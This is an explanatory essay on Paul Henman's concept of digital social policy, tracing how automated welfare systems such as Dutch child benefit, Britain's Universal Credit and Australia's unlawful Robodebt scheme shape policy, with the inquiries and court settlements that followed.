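# Paul Henman on digital social policy and automated welfare administration

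## What does Henman mean by digital social policy?

The Australian sociologist Paul Henman uses the term "digital social policy" for social policy that governments shape and carry out through digital technology, and for the study of it. Social policy covers the benefits and services a state provides to support people, such as pensions, unemployment payments, child protection and disability care. Henman claims that software, data and apps help to determine what the policy is and whom it reaches, whereas a common view is that parliament and ministers settle the policy and computers only make it faster and cheaper to administer.

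*Digital Social Policy* (Henman, 2022) describes benefit systems that already work in the following way. A woman who loses her job applies for unemployment benefit on her phone, using an app that accepts answers only in the form its designers provided for. She reports her earnings through it every fortnight, and the agency's computers compare her reports with tax records and perhaps with data from her bank. If two figures disagree, a program suspends her payment or sends her a debt notice before any official has looked at the case. Somebody had to choose which records count as evidence of income, how big a discrepancy has to be to trigger action, and whether the money stops before or after she has had a chance to explain. If the legislation doesn't cover these points, whoever specifies the program decides them.

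Henman made the claim most bluntly in the Centre for Policy Futures' *Submission to UN digital technology, social protection and human rights* (2019), a paper for a United Nations inquiry. He wrote that staff and claimants often assume a computer's decision is objective and defer to it even when it is wrong, so "computer code becomes de facto policy and law". The argument depends on this deference, because if officials routinely overrode bad results and claimants routinely appealed, the code's output would be closer to a draft decision. Henman presents this as an observation from more than 20 years of research on Australia, Britain and other rich countries, and gives no figure for how often people defer.

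An algorithm is a sequence of precise steps that turns inputs into an output. For example, it can calculate a payment rate from a claimant's earnings and rent. Programmers may write every rule themselves. In machine learning, a program derives its rule from statistical patterns in past cases, and even its makers may struggle to explain why someone got a particular result. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer systems to make, or help make, administrative decisions. It covers both a risk score that an official reads before deciding and a program that cancels a payment without human oversight.

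Henman took a first-class honours degree in computer science in 1989 and a doctorate in the sociology of technology and social policy in 1996, with a thesis on computers in Australia's Department of Social Security. From 1996 to 1999 he was a policy analyst in the Australian government, where he asked too many "career-limiting questions", according to *Paul Henman*, his staff profile at the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. His University of Queensland profile, *Professor Paul Henman*, lists him as the current Professor of Digital Sociology and Social Policy and the leader of the centre's work on social services.

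### Automation, apps and advice

Henman (2018) uses the term in the subtitle of *Of algorithms, Apps and advice*, an article published in the Journal of Asian Public Policy, online in July 2018 and in print the next year. The article reviews recent research on new technologies in government and their effects on citizens and service users, covering automation, apps and digital advice in turn. Henman later cited it on the spread of chatbots and online services, which suggests the kind of thing "advice" covers.

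Henman concluded that digital services often fail to deliver the gains in efficiency, quality, openness and accountability that governments had promised. He therefore argued that researchers should ask political questions about who holds power when an agency adopts a technology, whether the technology undermines principles of policy and administration, and whether it leaves the population more segmented, fragmented and controlled. In *Technological innovations and social development in Asia*, the introduction to the same journal issue, Li and Piachaud (2019) were also cautious, writing that people expect wonders of technology but that the outcomes are "far from being certain".

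A review of this sort can show that the promises fail in known cases. It cannot show how often they fail, and failures attract more study than systems that work. Henman does explain how the promise of efficiency can fail. He told the UN inquiry that automation raised productivity in social security but did not systematically reduce jobs, because agencies used the gain to change policies more often, make rules more complicated, and increase surveillance and compliance checks. An agency can therefore process each claim more cheaply and still save no money overall.

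### A neglected subject

Henman gives a fuller account in the 2022 paper, which he calls a "primer, map or navigational tool". It runs from the history of welfare computing to four priorities for future work. That history goes back to at least the 1950s. Britain's pensions ministry included a photograph of its new "Automatic Data Processing equipment" in its 1959 report, and Australia's Department of Social Security began electronic payments to pensioners in 1967.

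Henman was surprised by how little social policy scholars had written about the subject. He searched four leading journals from their founding to the end of 2021: the Journal of Social Policy, Social Policy and Administration, Critical Social Policy, and Social Policy and Society. Only 11 research papers had "digital" in the title, abstract or keywords. Adding "computer", "automation", "electronic" and "ICT" (information and communications technology) brought the total to 22. The earliest was Adler and Du Feu's 1977 study of a computer-based information system for welfare benefits. The next, by Henman himself, came 20 years later. Such papers made up less than half a percent of what each journal had published, rising to about one percent over the last two decades.

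The keyword count shows that authors hardly ever flag the subject, but it is weaker evidence that they ignored it. The search words leave out "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "surveillance" and "information technology". Henman's reference list includes a 2020 article by Desiere and Struyven on using artificial intelligence to classify jobseekers, and a 2008 article by Henman and Marston on welfare surveillance. Both appeared in the Journal of Social Policy, and neither has a search word in its title, though an abstract or a keyword may still have brought them into the count. An author might also discuss the computer system behind a benefit sanction at length without listing it as a keyword.

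The four journals also don't cover the whole field. Bovens and Zouridis published their account of the shift from caseworkers to software in Public Administration Review, and Henman published much of his own work in journals of sociology, electronic government and internet policy. Scholars were studying welfare computing, so the count suggests only that they seldom did so under that label in the journals where their colleagues debated social policy.

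It also stops five years ago, and the subject has since moved towards the mainstream. *Fostering Socially and Ecologically Sustainable Digitalisation of Welfare States* (Saikkonen and Choroszewicz, 2025) introduced a journal issue devoted to it. In *Data, AI and Digital Infrastructure. Reshaping the Moral Economy of Welfare States*, van Gerven, Halvorsen and colleagues convened a stream of papers for a Lisbon conference of ESPAnet, the European network of social policy researchers. The stream's premise, that data and digital technologies are not neutral, is close to Henman's starting point.

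Henman suggests that so few people in these journals had taken up the subject because social policy scholars regard technology as part of administration, which they treat as separate from the substance of policy. He recognizes a problem with this explanation, since scholars of public administration have complained of the same neglect in their own discipline. He therefore also suggests that social scientists in general overlook anything nonhuman and that few of them have technical training. The count can't show which of these explanations is right. The first matters most to his concept of digital social policy, because that concept depends on the claim that administration and policy can't be so neatly separated.

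### What the research needs

Henman wants digital social policy to be a sub-discipline, and he sets four conceptual requirements for it. Its researchers need to treat technology as one of the things that shape society, examine what a given system allows or prevents, understand data and algorithms, and analyse power.

To meet the requirement about technology and society, Henman favours actor-network theory, which sociologists such as Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed. The theory explains events by tracing the connections among people and things. An "actor" is anything that affects the outcome, whether or not it has intentions. Henman wants to avoid assuming either that technology determines what society becomes or that society can do whatever it likes with technology.

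In the Centre for Policy Futures submission, Henman sketches the history of social assistance, which pays people according to need. Because computers require clearly defined data and operations, agencies computerised their accounts and insurance records early and discretionary assistance late. As they automated assistance, particularly in Britain, the rules became more codified and officials lost discretion. Computers were only part of the cause, because welfare rights campaigners had been pressing for the same shift, from "discretionary charity" to "specified rights". Other countries, notably in Scandinavia, built systems to support front-line staff instead of replacing them. Galis and Vlassis, in *Digitalization, Data and Welfare*, work from a similar premise, that welfare practices and digital technologies construct the welfare state together.

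An object's affordances are what its design makes easy, hard or impossible for the person using it. Henman takes from the sociologist Jenny Davis a list of verbs for describing them: artefacts request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage and refuse. The online form is a clear example in welfare. Robodebt was an unlawful Australian scheme that raised welfare debts from averaged income data. Henman's 2017 paper on it, *The computer says ‘DEBT’*, observed that people who got a letter could confirm or correct their income on a website but say little else. A claimant with a complicated story could have explained it to an official in person, but the form had no place for it, and staff had orders to send people back to the form.

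The design of benefits software can constrain governments as well as claimants. *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*, an article that draws on couples' experience of claiming Britain's main working-age benefit, warns that rigid parameters in the benefit's software may restrict the options for reforming it. A minister with the votes and the money for a change could then still have to wait until somebody rebuilt the system. This is perhaps the clearest case for Henman's claim, since the software limits the policy before anyone delivers it. However, the evidence is tentative, because the article says only that the software "may" have this effect.

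Understanding data and algorithms, as required here, involves both a working knowledge of them, including machine learning, and the ability to assess them critically. The people who build these systems build in their own ideas of how the world works and what is worth recording. Employment services that score jobseekers on their risk of long-term unemployment show why technical knowledge matters. In the UN submission, Henman objects that such a score is based on the profiles of people with similar characteristics and establishes nothing certain about the person being scored. He adds that sorting people by risk can exaggerate small differences.

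Suppose the cut-off for extra help is 50 percent, and two people score 49 and 51 on a scale with a margin of error of five points either way. The service treats them differently, although their scores give almost no reason to think they differ. A researcher who has never looked at the margin of error will mistake the two categories for two kinds of people.

Henman notes that critics of digital technology have concentrated on surveillance. He also draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, for whom power works through categories, norms and records as much as through commands. Writers in this tradition use the term "algorithmic governmentality" to describe how authorities divide a population into segments, estimate what each is likely to do, and govern each one differently. Henman and Marston studied an Australian case in which families could receive the same benefit through the social security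 system or the tax system, and the authorities treated them differently depending on which they used. The families' need for the money doesn't explain the difference. Henman attributes it to the old distinction between the deserving and the undeserving poor, which he thinks drives whether governments use technology to support people or to control them.

Political economy, the study of who owns, pays and profits, brings companies into the analysis. Governments buy welfare software from commercial suppliers, and Henman complains that governments can then deflect responsibility by declaring its workings commercially confidential. He leaves open how all these traditions fit together. This matters because a theory that treats both people and things as actors offers no ready way to ask who gains from the arrangement.

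### Methods

For the practical work, Henman recommends methods he groups under computational social science, which uses software to gather and analyse large bodies of data. Agencies hold enormous administrative datasets, and researchers can use records with geographical codes to map where social problems concentrate. They can use text analysis to compare governments' policy responses to COVID-19, or how newspapers in different countries present refugees. Network analysis lets them chart the links among organisations, for instance by collecting the hyperlinks between disability services' websites. Researchers can also read social media posts as evidence of attitudes to welfare, or run online experiments, as Henman and Graham did when they compared a government web portal with Google as ways of finding official information.

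Few of these methods can be used to study the inner workings of a benefits agency. They suit research on what people write, link to and search for, but the concept calls for studying code that cancels payments. Henman had explained in 2017 that such code is hard to study because people may not know an algorithm is there, its workings are hard to penetrate, and governments are guarded about them, particularly when a contractor runs the system. Outsiders can typically study only the reported effects and what officials and others say in general terms. His own paper that year drew on press reports, a Senate inquiry, an Ombudsman's investigation and his personal knowledge of the agency. Documents that inquiries force into the open are likely to be more useful for examining the central claim about software and policy than any amount of text analysis.

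### Digital government and the digital welfare state

In the 2022 paper, Henman doesn't define digital social policy in one sentence. He uses the term for both the policies and the proposed sub-discipline, and it overlaps with two better-known terms.

Digital government is the broadest of these terms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, distinguishes it from e-government, which puts existing transactions such as tax payments online. In digital government, technology is an integral part of how a state modernises itself "to create public value". The term therefore covers far more than welfare. It also implies approval, whereas Henman leaves open whether a digital policy benefits people.

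The term "digital welfare state" owes much of its popularity to the international lawyer Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty. In his 2019 *Report of the Special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston wrote that such states already existed or were emerging in many countries. He made disapproval part of the term's meaning by defining them as states that use data and technology to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish".

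Henman also uses the term "digital welfare state". In *Introduction to the digital welfare state*, which opened a special issue of the Journal of Sociology, van Toorn, Henman and Soldatić (2024) connected digitalisation with closer scrutiny, sorting and surveillance of welfare recipients. They also stressed how much human labour digital welfare requires. The term differs from digital social policy mainly in scope. A digital welfare state is a kind of state, or a stage that states reach, but governments can make digital social policy well before that stage, and its history includes the electronic pension payments of 1967.

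The Finnish social policy scholar Minna van Gerven doubts that anyone has shown such a stage to exist. In *Studying social policy in the digital age*, she objects that writers on the digital welfare state call it new without defining what is new about it. She separates three processes that the term conflates: digitalisation, in which people organise social life around digital technologies; automation, in which a technical process replaces human action; and datafication, in which an activity becomes data that someone can analyse.

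She uses a scale from the political scientist Peter Hall to judge how far welfare states have changed. A first-order change adds new instruments, a second-order change alters particular institutions or policy areas, and a third-order change replaces the basic paradigm. She found in 2021 that Europe's welfare states had reached the second order. Digital administration had changed the logic by which they deliver services but had not replaced the idea of welfare rights and protection. Henman's claim is compatible with that finding, because a government can still aim to protect people from poverty while its software changes who qualifies, on what conditions, and for how much.

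## How do digital systems change welfare policy itself?

In a 2022 paper, Henman argues that digital technology has changed how agencies administer benefits, what the benefits consist of, and how governments steer and check the system. Each change begins with something computers do easily, such as applying the same rule to millions of cases or comparing one agency's records with another's.

### From caseworkers to software

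Once agencies had automated their routine records and payments, they began automating decisions that had needed an official's judgement. Henman describes the effect on officials using a scheme from the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002). *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* illustrates the scheme with the office that awarded Dutch student grants.

For decades that office treated a grant as a favour. Officials judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, and they often knew the students personally. If a shopkeeper kept bad accounts, an official estimated the family's income. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

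This was a street-level bureaucracy, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an agency whose staff deal directly with the public and have wide discretion. Lipsky argued that their decisions effectively become the public policy. Henman makes a similar claim about computer code, with the programmer in place of the clerk.

The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. To automate more of the assessment, it had to spell out steps that officials had previously decided themselves. It moved towards a screen-level bureaucracy, in which an official still handles each case but works through fixed fields and programmed decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the ordinary cases and officials see only the exceptions. The remaining discretion lies largely with the people who design the system.

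*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how Dutch child benefit had become largely automated by the mid-2010s. When parents register a birth, the municipality's database sends the details to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computer prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer made 77 percent of the decisions. Officials handled the cases that the system had flagged as possible fraud, and those that had an international element and too little data. The rate changes automatically when the child turns 6 and again at 12. The decision also goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing a claim for a means-tested supplement.

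Zouridis and colleagues also report that agencies write detailed rules to match the algorithms as closely as possible, and that governments adapt the law where necessary. This directly supports Henman's argument, because it shows legislation itself being changed to suit the software.

Codified rules limit discretion, but they also make entitlements clearer. Someone who can read the rule can work out what she is owed and appeal if she gets less, and her grant no longer depends on an official's opinion of her. However, a rule can cover only the circumstances its drafters anticipated. Henman accepts both effects and adds that officials and citizens seem to have grown more distant even in Scandinavia, where agencies built systems to support their staff.

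Automation may also hide front-line discretion without removing it, as Jorna and Wagenaar found in research cited by Zouridis and colleagues. An official who knows what the program will do with an answer can choose how to enter the facts. Zouridis and colleagues also limit their argument to large agencies that make routine decisions, such as tax and benefits offices, and make no such claim about schools, courts or social work.

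### Differentiation and conditionality

When clerks calculated benefits by hand, every additional rate took staff time and led to more mistakes. Once a program holds the data, another rate costs little to run. This makes differentiation more practical, so governments can give groups or individuals different payments, services or scrutiny according to their data. Henman's examples include separate rates for particular populations, regions and levels of need or risk. Officials might once have made such allowances case by case, but now they are built into a complicated set of rules. Simulation software helps ministers design these policies by estimating who would gain and lose before a rule takes effect.

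Conditionality makes a benefit depend on behaviour or circumstances. In *Conditional Citizenship?*, Henman (2011) observed that governments around the world were increasingly using new forms of conditionality, although some policies had always had conditions. Networked computers make it easier to attach a condition from one policy area to a payment from another. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Social Development's *Obligations and sanctions rapid evidence review paper 7 social obligations*, Australia made childcare benefits and lump-sum maternity payments conditional on immunisation, and extended the condition to its Family Tax Benefit from 1 July 2012.

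In simplified form, a child payment of this kind could work as follows:

1. Parliament makes the payment depend on a fact that another body records, such as a child's vaccinations or school attendance.
2. The health register or the school sends its records to the benefits agency.
3. A program matches each child in the benefit file with a child in the other file, using an identity number or a name and date of birth.
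4. The program tests the matched record against the condition. Somebody has to specify what happens if it finds no record.
5. If the child fails the test, the program cuts or stops the payment and sends a letter. The parents then have to get the record corrected or prove an exemption.

Much of the policy lies in the third and fourth steps. The program may not distinguish between an unvaccinated child, a child vaccinated abroad and a child whose name a clinic misspelled. For attendance, the result may depend on whether a school coded an absence as illness or truancy. Legislators may have set the condition without considering any of this.

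Linked databases aren't strictly necessary for such a policy. The same New Zealand review describes Britain's Sure Start Maternity Grant, which required a health professional to certify, as a signed form can, that the parent had received advice on maternal and child health. Linking databases makes it easy to check every family repeatedly and to apply the penalty without anyone deciding to.

Enforcing a condition also does not necessarily change what parents do. *How much behavioural conditionality is too much?*, a post on the Australian policy blog Power to Persuade, describes the scheme that tied Aboriginal parents' payments to school attendance as a failure. It adds that some immunisation experts would rather fund conversations between hesitant parents and health professionals they trust. The post is weak evidence on whether penalties work, but even a perfect match between two databases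 would not settle that question.

### Data that return to policy

Automated administration also turns claims, payments and breaches into statistics, which managers use to run their offices and ministers use to revise the rules. In *The bane and benefits of computers in Australia's Department of Social Security*, Henman (1999) presented case studies of two new policies at the department, where he then worked, and identified six uses of computers, ranging from administering and automating policy to monitoring it, evaluating it and modelling possible future policy. New Zealand's "social investment" approach analyses administrative data with actuarial methods, like those insurers use, to decide where to direct social security and child protection services.

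This can reinforce itself. If a group appears from the data to stay on benefits for a long time, the government may monitor it more closely, and the agency will then know even more about that group and comparatively less about everyone else.

Digital records can make decisions easier to check. An appeal body can reconstruct what happened in a case, and an auditor can in principle examine the code, whereas nobody can examine a clerk's hunch. Henman thinks that official secrecy, complicated algorithms and a widespread belief that the computer is right can cancel these advantages.

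### How people lose out

Lipsky coined the phrase "bureaucratic disentitlement" for people losing benefits through obscure administrative practices, without an open change in the law. Henman suggests updating it to "algorithmic disentitlement", which he attributes to digital systems requiring more data from claimants and to people treating the output as objective. A claimant who misses a deadline for reporting her earnings may lose money and then struggle to convince anyone that the result is wrong.

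Automation can also prevent such losses. Dutch parents receive child benefit with almost no effort, so few can miss out because they didn't know about it. Adams, writing for the OECD, finds that many member countries use data to pre-fill forms and to alert vulnerable people to benefits they qualify for. Her evidence includes governments' answers to a 2023 questionnaire, and governments have reason to describe their own services favorably. Whether automation causes or prevents losses depends heavily on what the program does by default when information is missing or nobody has applied.

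The evidence on whether officials defer to the computer is mixed. Officials who adjust what they enter to get the outcome they want are not deferring to it. When a system takes its data directly from employers or other agencies, officials can't make those adjustments and may have no way to test a result they doubt.

Surveillance is unequal partly because means-tested benefits require far more personal information than insurance benefits do. Computers make surveillance affordable, but they don't account for this inequality. In the Centre for Policy Futures submission, Henman pointed to Australia's Cashless Debit Card, which governments imposed on communities with high welfare use. In 2019 the card restricted 80 percent of a recipient's income to certain shops, which let the authorities monitor spending. Henman also observed that age pensioners and disabled people get better treatment than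 unemployed people and sole parents.

Henman objects that agencies using risk scores treat people according to "calculated futures" rather than anything they have done. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the Flemish employment service, whose model used a proxy for ethnicity to predict long-term unemployment. Among people who later found work, those born outside Belgium were more than twice as likely as the Belgian-born to have been wrongly labelled "high-risk".

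The harm from such an error depends on how the label is used. The Flemish model recommended either job-matching or training, and an adviser could override it. The same error would do more harm if it triggered a fraud investigation. Henman similarly accepts the use of risk scores to direct extra support but not to direct coercion. Banning the scores would not end prediction, because caseworkers also guess who will find a job. In privatised employment services, some providers concentrate on the people who look easiest to place and neglect the rest.

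### What is left for technology to explain?

Henman denies that technology determines policy, and his research with the Edinburgh scholar Michael Adler supports this view. Henman and Adler (2001), in *Information technology and transformations in social security policy and administration*, concluded from a review that countries had adopted similar technologies in different ways. But if the same technology can serve opposite purposes, it is harder to say what the technology itself contributes.

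The best source on this question is a survey that Adler and Henman (2005) published in *Computerisation and E-Government in Social Security*. In 2000 they sent questionnaires to 23 experts inside and outside government about how computers had affected social security in 13 rich countries since 1985. A smaller survey followed in 2004.

| Effect of computerisation, 1985–2000 | Experts' reports from 13 countries |
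| --- | --- |
| Accompanied changes in work processes | Agreement in all 13 |
| Staff numbers | Fell in 10 |
| Deskilling of staff | Rose in Australia, Canada, Ireland and the UK; fell in Finland and the Netherlands |
| Targeted surveillance at risk groups | Agreement in 10; disagreement in Germany, Sweden and the US |
| Helped simplify policy | Agreement in 4; disagreement in 7 |

Controlling staff was the leading aim overall, closely followed by controlling claimants and governing administrative processes. Countries with strong trade unions were less inclined to use computers to control staff. Officials' discretion had increased in Denmark and the Netherlands, perhaps because computers there gave front-line staff better information. Means-testing had grown in most countries, but not in Denmark, Norway or the United States. Adler and Henman attribute such differences to "technical capability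 and political will".

The similarities between the countries better show the effects of technology itself. Computerisation strengthened decision-making by well-defined rules in all of them, though their politics differed greatly. This fits the Dutch grants office, where automating a step meant formalising it. It suggests that computers make administration rely more on explicit rules and make some policies affordable, while politics determines whether those policies support people or control them.

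Even this is hard to establish, because the period also brought new management methods to most of these countries. The number of Dutch students applying for grants was rising too, which would have favoured standard rules anyway. The survey included no country without computers for comparison. It also relied on the opinions of one or two experts per country, including Henman, and IBM helped pay for it. Adler and Henman call the findings "at best, provisional".

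Henman told the UN inquiry in 2019 that the productivity gains had gone into complexity and checks, not job cuts. The survey found that staff numbers fell, which counts against his claim about jobs. For the broader point he cited his own work from 1996, which predates the survey. The survey gives more support to the rest of his judgement. In nine countries computers mainly increased reviews of recipients' entitlement, and the experts mostly denied that computers had helped simplify policy. All but Ireland and Sweden used some of the savings to cut government spending, and most also expanded what their administrations did, but the savings did not go into higher benefits.

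### A monthly calculation in Britain

Britain's Universal Credit is an example of how an automated rule can affect a household. Rita Griffiths, of the University of Bath, examined it in *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*, which draws on interviews with 90 claimants in 53 households in England and Scotland in late 2018 and early 2019, and follow-up interviews with 63 participants in autumn 2020. The researchers came across the problems with automation while studying how couples managed work, care and money. The sample can't show how common those problems are nationally.

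Universal Credit replaced six other benefits. The tax authority supplies employers' wage reports, and a program recalculates each award from the wages received in the claimant's monthly assessment period. The period's dates are fixed, so if an employer pays early because of a bank holiday, two wage payments can fall into one period and none into the next.

Suppose a mother earns £1,000 a month after tax, and her benefit falls by 63 pence, the rate when Griffiths wrote, for each pound she earns above a monthly allowance of £300. Normally she loses 63 percent of £700, or £441, each month, for a total of £882 over two months. If both months' wages arrive in the first month, she loses 63 percent of £1,700, or £1,071, that month and nothing in the second. She is £189 worse off on the same earnings because she could use her allowance only once.

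Claimants in the study often couldn't tell how much they would get or whether the amount was right, and staff often couldn't explain it. Disputes could take months, and errors that staff fixed one month could return the next. Most of the extra work fell on women, and some mothers cut their hours or left their jobs, even though the benefit was meant to encourage paid work.

Politicians chose monthly assessment because they wanted the benefit to resemble a salary, and the live feed of wages made that practical. Once the system existed, a minister told a parliamentary committee that changing it was "not operationally deliverable". When four lone parents went to court over double-counted wages, the department argued that redesigning the system would cost more than £7 million. It lost, and then changed the rules for people on monthly salaries but not for those paid weekly or every four weeks.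 So the obstacle was at least partly the cost, which was small compared with the £1.7 billion in overpayments of the benefit in 2019–20. In this case, the software helps explain why a bad rule lasted, but it explains much less about why politicians adopted it.

Universal Credit also handled the surge in claims early in the COVID-19 pandemic well. About 3.7 million people applied after Britain's first lockdown began, around seven times the usual number, and the department paid more than nine in ten eligible claims in full and on time. It credited automation, although thousands of civil servants also moved from other work to process claims by hand.

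### Which decisions can a program make?

Considine and colleagues ask how much of an employment service an agency can automate, using Australia's plan to put most jobseekers on an online service from mid-2022 as their case. Software would generate a jobseeker's plan, record whether she had complied, and add demerit points that led to sanctions. They analysed the planned service and earlier research but did no fieldwork on the finished service, so they can identify likely weak points but can't say how often it fails.

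Considine and colleagues see advantages for jobseekers, who would spend less time travelling to appointments, could use the service at any hour and might avoid the humiliation that many associate with job centres. Suggesting vacancies suits automation well, since a bad suggestion does little harm and the jobseeker's response can improve the next one. Sanctions are different because they can cause hardship and often depend on whether someone had a good reason for missing an obligation. A "personal crisis" may be a valid reason in law, but a program can't easily determine whether the death of a pet counts as one. Considine and colleagues contrast the death of a recently acquired pet with that of a dog that had been company for ten years to someone living alone.

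The initial assessment may be harder still to automate. Australian jobseekers answer questions about things like mental illness, addiction, criminal convictions and violence at home, and their answers help determine how much support they get. Many don't disclose these things at first. Under the older service, they often told an adviser later, in person, and the adviser could have them reclassified. Under the planned online service, these jobseekers would have no adviser to tell.

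## What does Henman conclude from Robodebt?

Before it planned the online service for jobseekers, Australia ran Robodebt, a large scheme that took officials out of decisions about benefit debts. In 2017, while the scheme was still running, Henman concluded that its program misapplied social security law and that the process around it removed protections people normally have against a government agency. He also thought the scheme had been political from the start. In the title of a 2025 article, he denied that Robodebt was a "techno-failure".

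### From a tax record to a debt

Centrelink, then part of the Department of Human Services, pays Australia's social security benefits. Several of those benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink fortnight by fortnight. The Australian Taxation Office, which gets its figures from employers, held a total for the year. Robodebt set one record against the other. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, and Henman's 2017 paper describe the following steps:

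1. A program compared a person's income in the tax records for a past year with the income she had reported to Centrelink.
2. If the two didn't match, Centrelink sent her a letter asking her to log in and confirm or correct her income.
3. She had 21 days to respond.
4. If she didn't respond, or couldn't show what she had earned in each fortnight, the program spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, recalculated her benefit and raised a debt for the difference.
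5. Centrelink recovered the money by withholding part of a current recipient's payments, or sent a former recipient's debt to private collectors.

Centrelink had automated several of these steps before Robodebt, but officers had checked each mismatch before anyone alleged an overpayment. Under Robodebt, the steps ran one after another without officers, which is why Henman compares it to a system-level bureaucracy.

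The fourth step, income averaging, did most to discredit the scheme. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefit (13 fortnights) |
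| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit allowed after averaging | None claimed | $50 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | $450 |

The program calculates 13 overpayments of $450, or $5,850 in all, although she owes nothing and both she and her employer reported her earnings correctly. If she misses the letter, a ten percent collection charge adds another $585. Averaging is accurate for someone whose pay never changes, but these benefits exist to support people through fortnights when they earn little or nothing.

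Henman identified a second error, in which the program counted one job as two because Centrelink's records gave the employer's public name and the tax records gave its registered business name. For example, someone on the same invented benefit who earns a steady $300 a fortnight receives $400. If the program counts her wage twice, she seems entitled to only $250, which produces a false debt of $3,900 over a year. Averaging does no harm here because her wage is steady. Henman thought a more sophisticated program could have matched the two names. He gives no figures for how often either error happened.

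### Henman's analysis in 2017

Henman divides his analysis into the algorithm's performance, its place in administration, its effects on people, and its politics. On performance, he concludes that the program "failed to correctly apply the law" because it raised debts against people who had received exactly what the Social Security Act entitled them to.

In discussing administration, Henman asks what happened to the ordinary rules of fair dealing. Anyone who claims a debt normally has to prove it, but under Robodebt the supposed debtor had to disprove it. People might need income records from six years earlier, although Centrelink itself advised keeping them for six months. Sometimes Centrelink already had the evidence on file, but staff were not allowed to use it, and Centrelink reportedly refused to give copies to people who asked. Henman also cites press reports of a whistleblower who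 said managers told staff not to step in when they suspected a debt was wrong.

The program treated no response as agreement, even when the letter had gone to an old address. By March 2017, more than 6,500 of the 217,403 notices issued, about three percent, had gone to old addresses. The law allowed the ten percent charge for people who refused to cooperate, but the program applied it to those who hadn't responded or hadn't given what counted as a reasonable excuse. Centrelink also didn't explain how it had calculated a debt, so it was hard for anyone to identify errors.

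Even with a correct formula, people would still have had to disprove debts that nobody had explained. An officer who could look at a payslip might have caught many of the false debts before a letter went out. The administrative part of the paper is therefore more useful than the part about performance, because it explains why the errors reached people.

Those people were more likely than other Australians to have a disability, a mental illness or little education. Some paid debts they didn't owe, sometimes by credit card, and others could no longer afford travel or food for their children. Centrelink had marked certain clients as vulnerable, but the program didn't use the markers until a later update. In at least one case, the family of a man with a history of mental illness linked his suicide to the debt collection. Henman's sources establish that people suffered serious harm, but not how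 many.

The fourth part of Henman's conclusion is that Robodebt was a political project "clothed in technical efficiency and objectivity", which served to rewrite the principles by which Centrelink worked. The government had announced the scheme as a budget saving, after attacking public debt while in opposition. Henman also pointed to the government's response when journalists began reporting the errors in late 2016. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, insisted that the system was working, the head of the department blamed clients, and Centrelink released personal information about some of the people who had complained publicly.

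This is good evidence of how ministers and officials defended the scheme, but weaker evidence of what they intended when they designed it. To show their intentions, Henman would have needed the internal documents, which came out years later.

### What the inquiries and courts found

In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the scheme was consistent with the legislation. Henman had read the same legislation and concluded that averaging was not consistent with it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful later that year, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's press statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government stopped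 raising debts from averaged income alone, cancelled the existing ones and promised refunds.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, then established that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had advised in 2014 that the proposed averaging was unlawful. It also found that a cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 from a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, although officials intended to use averaging. *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ, quotes the verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

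The Ombudsman had also been working from misleading information. At a meeting in January 2017 a senior official, Serena Wilson, did not mention the 2014 advice. Officials later handed it over but claimed that the plans for averaging had since changed, which the Royal Commission found was false. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they prepared the 2015 proposal.

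It judged both to be serious corrupt conduct but referred neither to prosecutors because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised officials to develop the proposal.

Counts of the people affected differ. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister's statement gives more than 500,000 victims, and The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) puts the first class action at 648,000 people. Different definitions explain part of the gap. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the class includes people whose debts Centrelink calculated from income details they supplied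 after getting a letter, rather than by averaging.

The first class action ended in 2021 with a settlement of $112 million. The Commonwealth also consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In 2024 two members of the class sought to appeal, arguing that evidence given to the Royal Commission made that settlement unfair. The Commonwealth agreed to pay a further $548.5 million without admitting liability. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, up to $13.5 million is for legal costs and up to $60 million is for running the settlement.

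The court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. The broadcaster SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, which works out at $3,800 each before any commission for the company that funded the case. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the law firm in charge expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

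### Was it a failure of technology?

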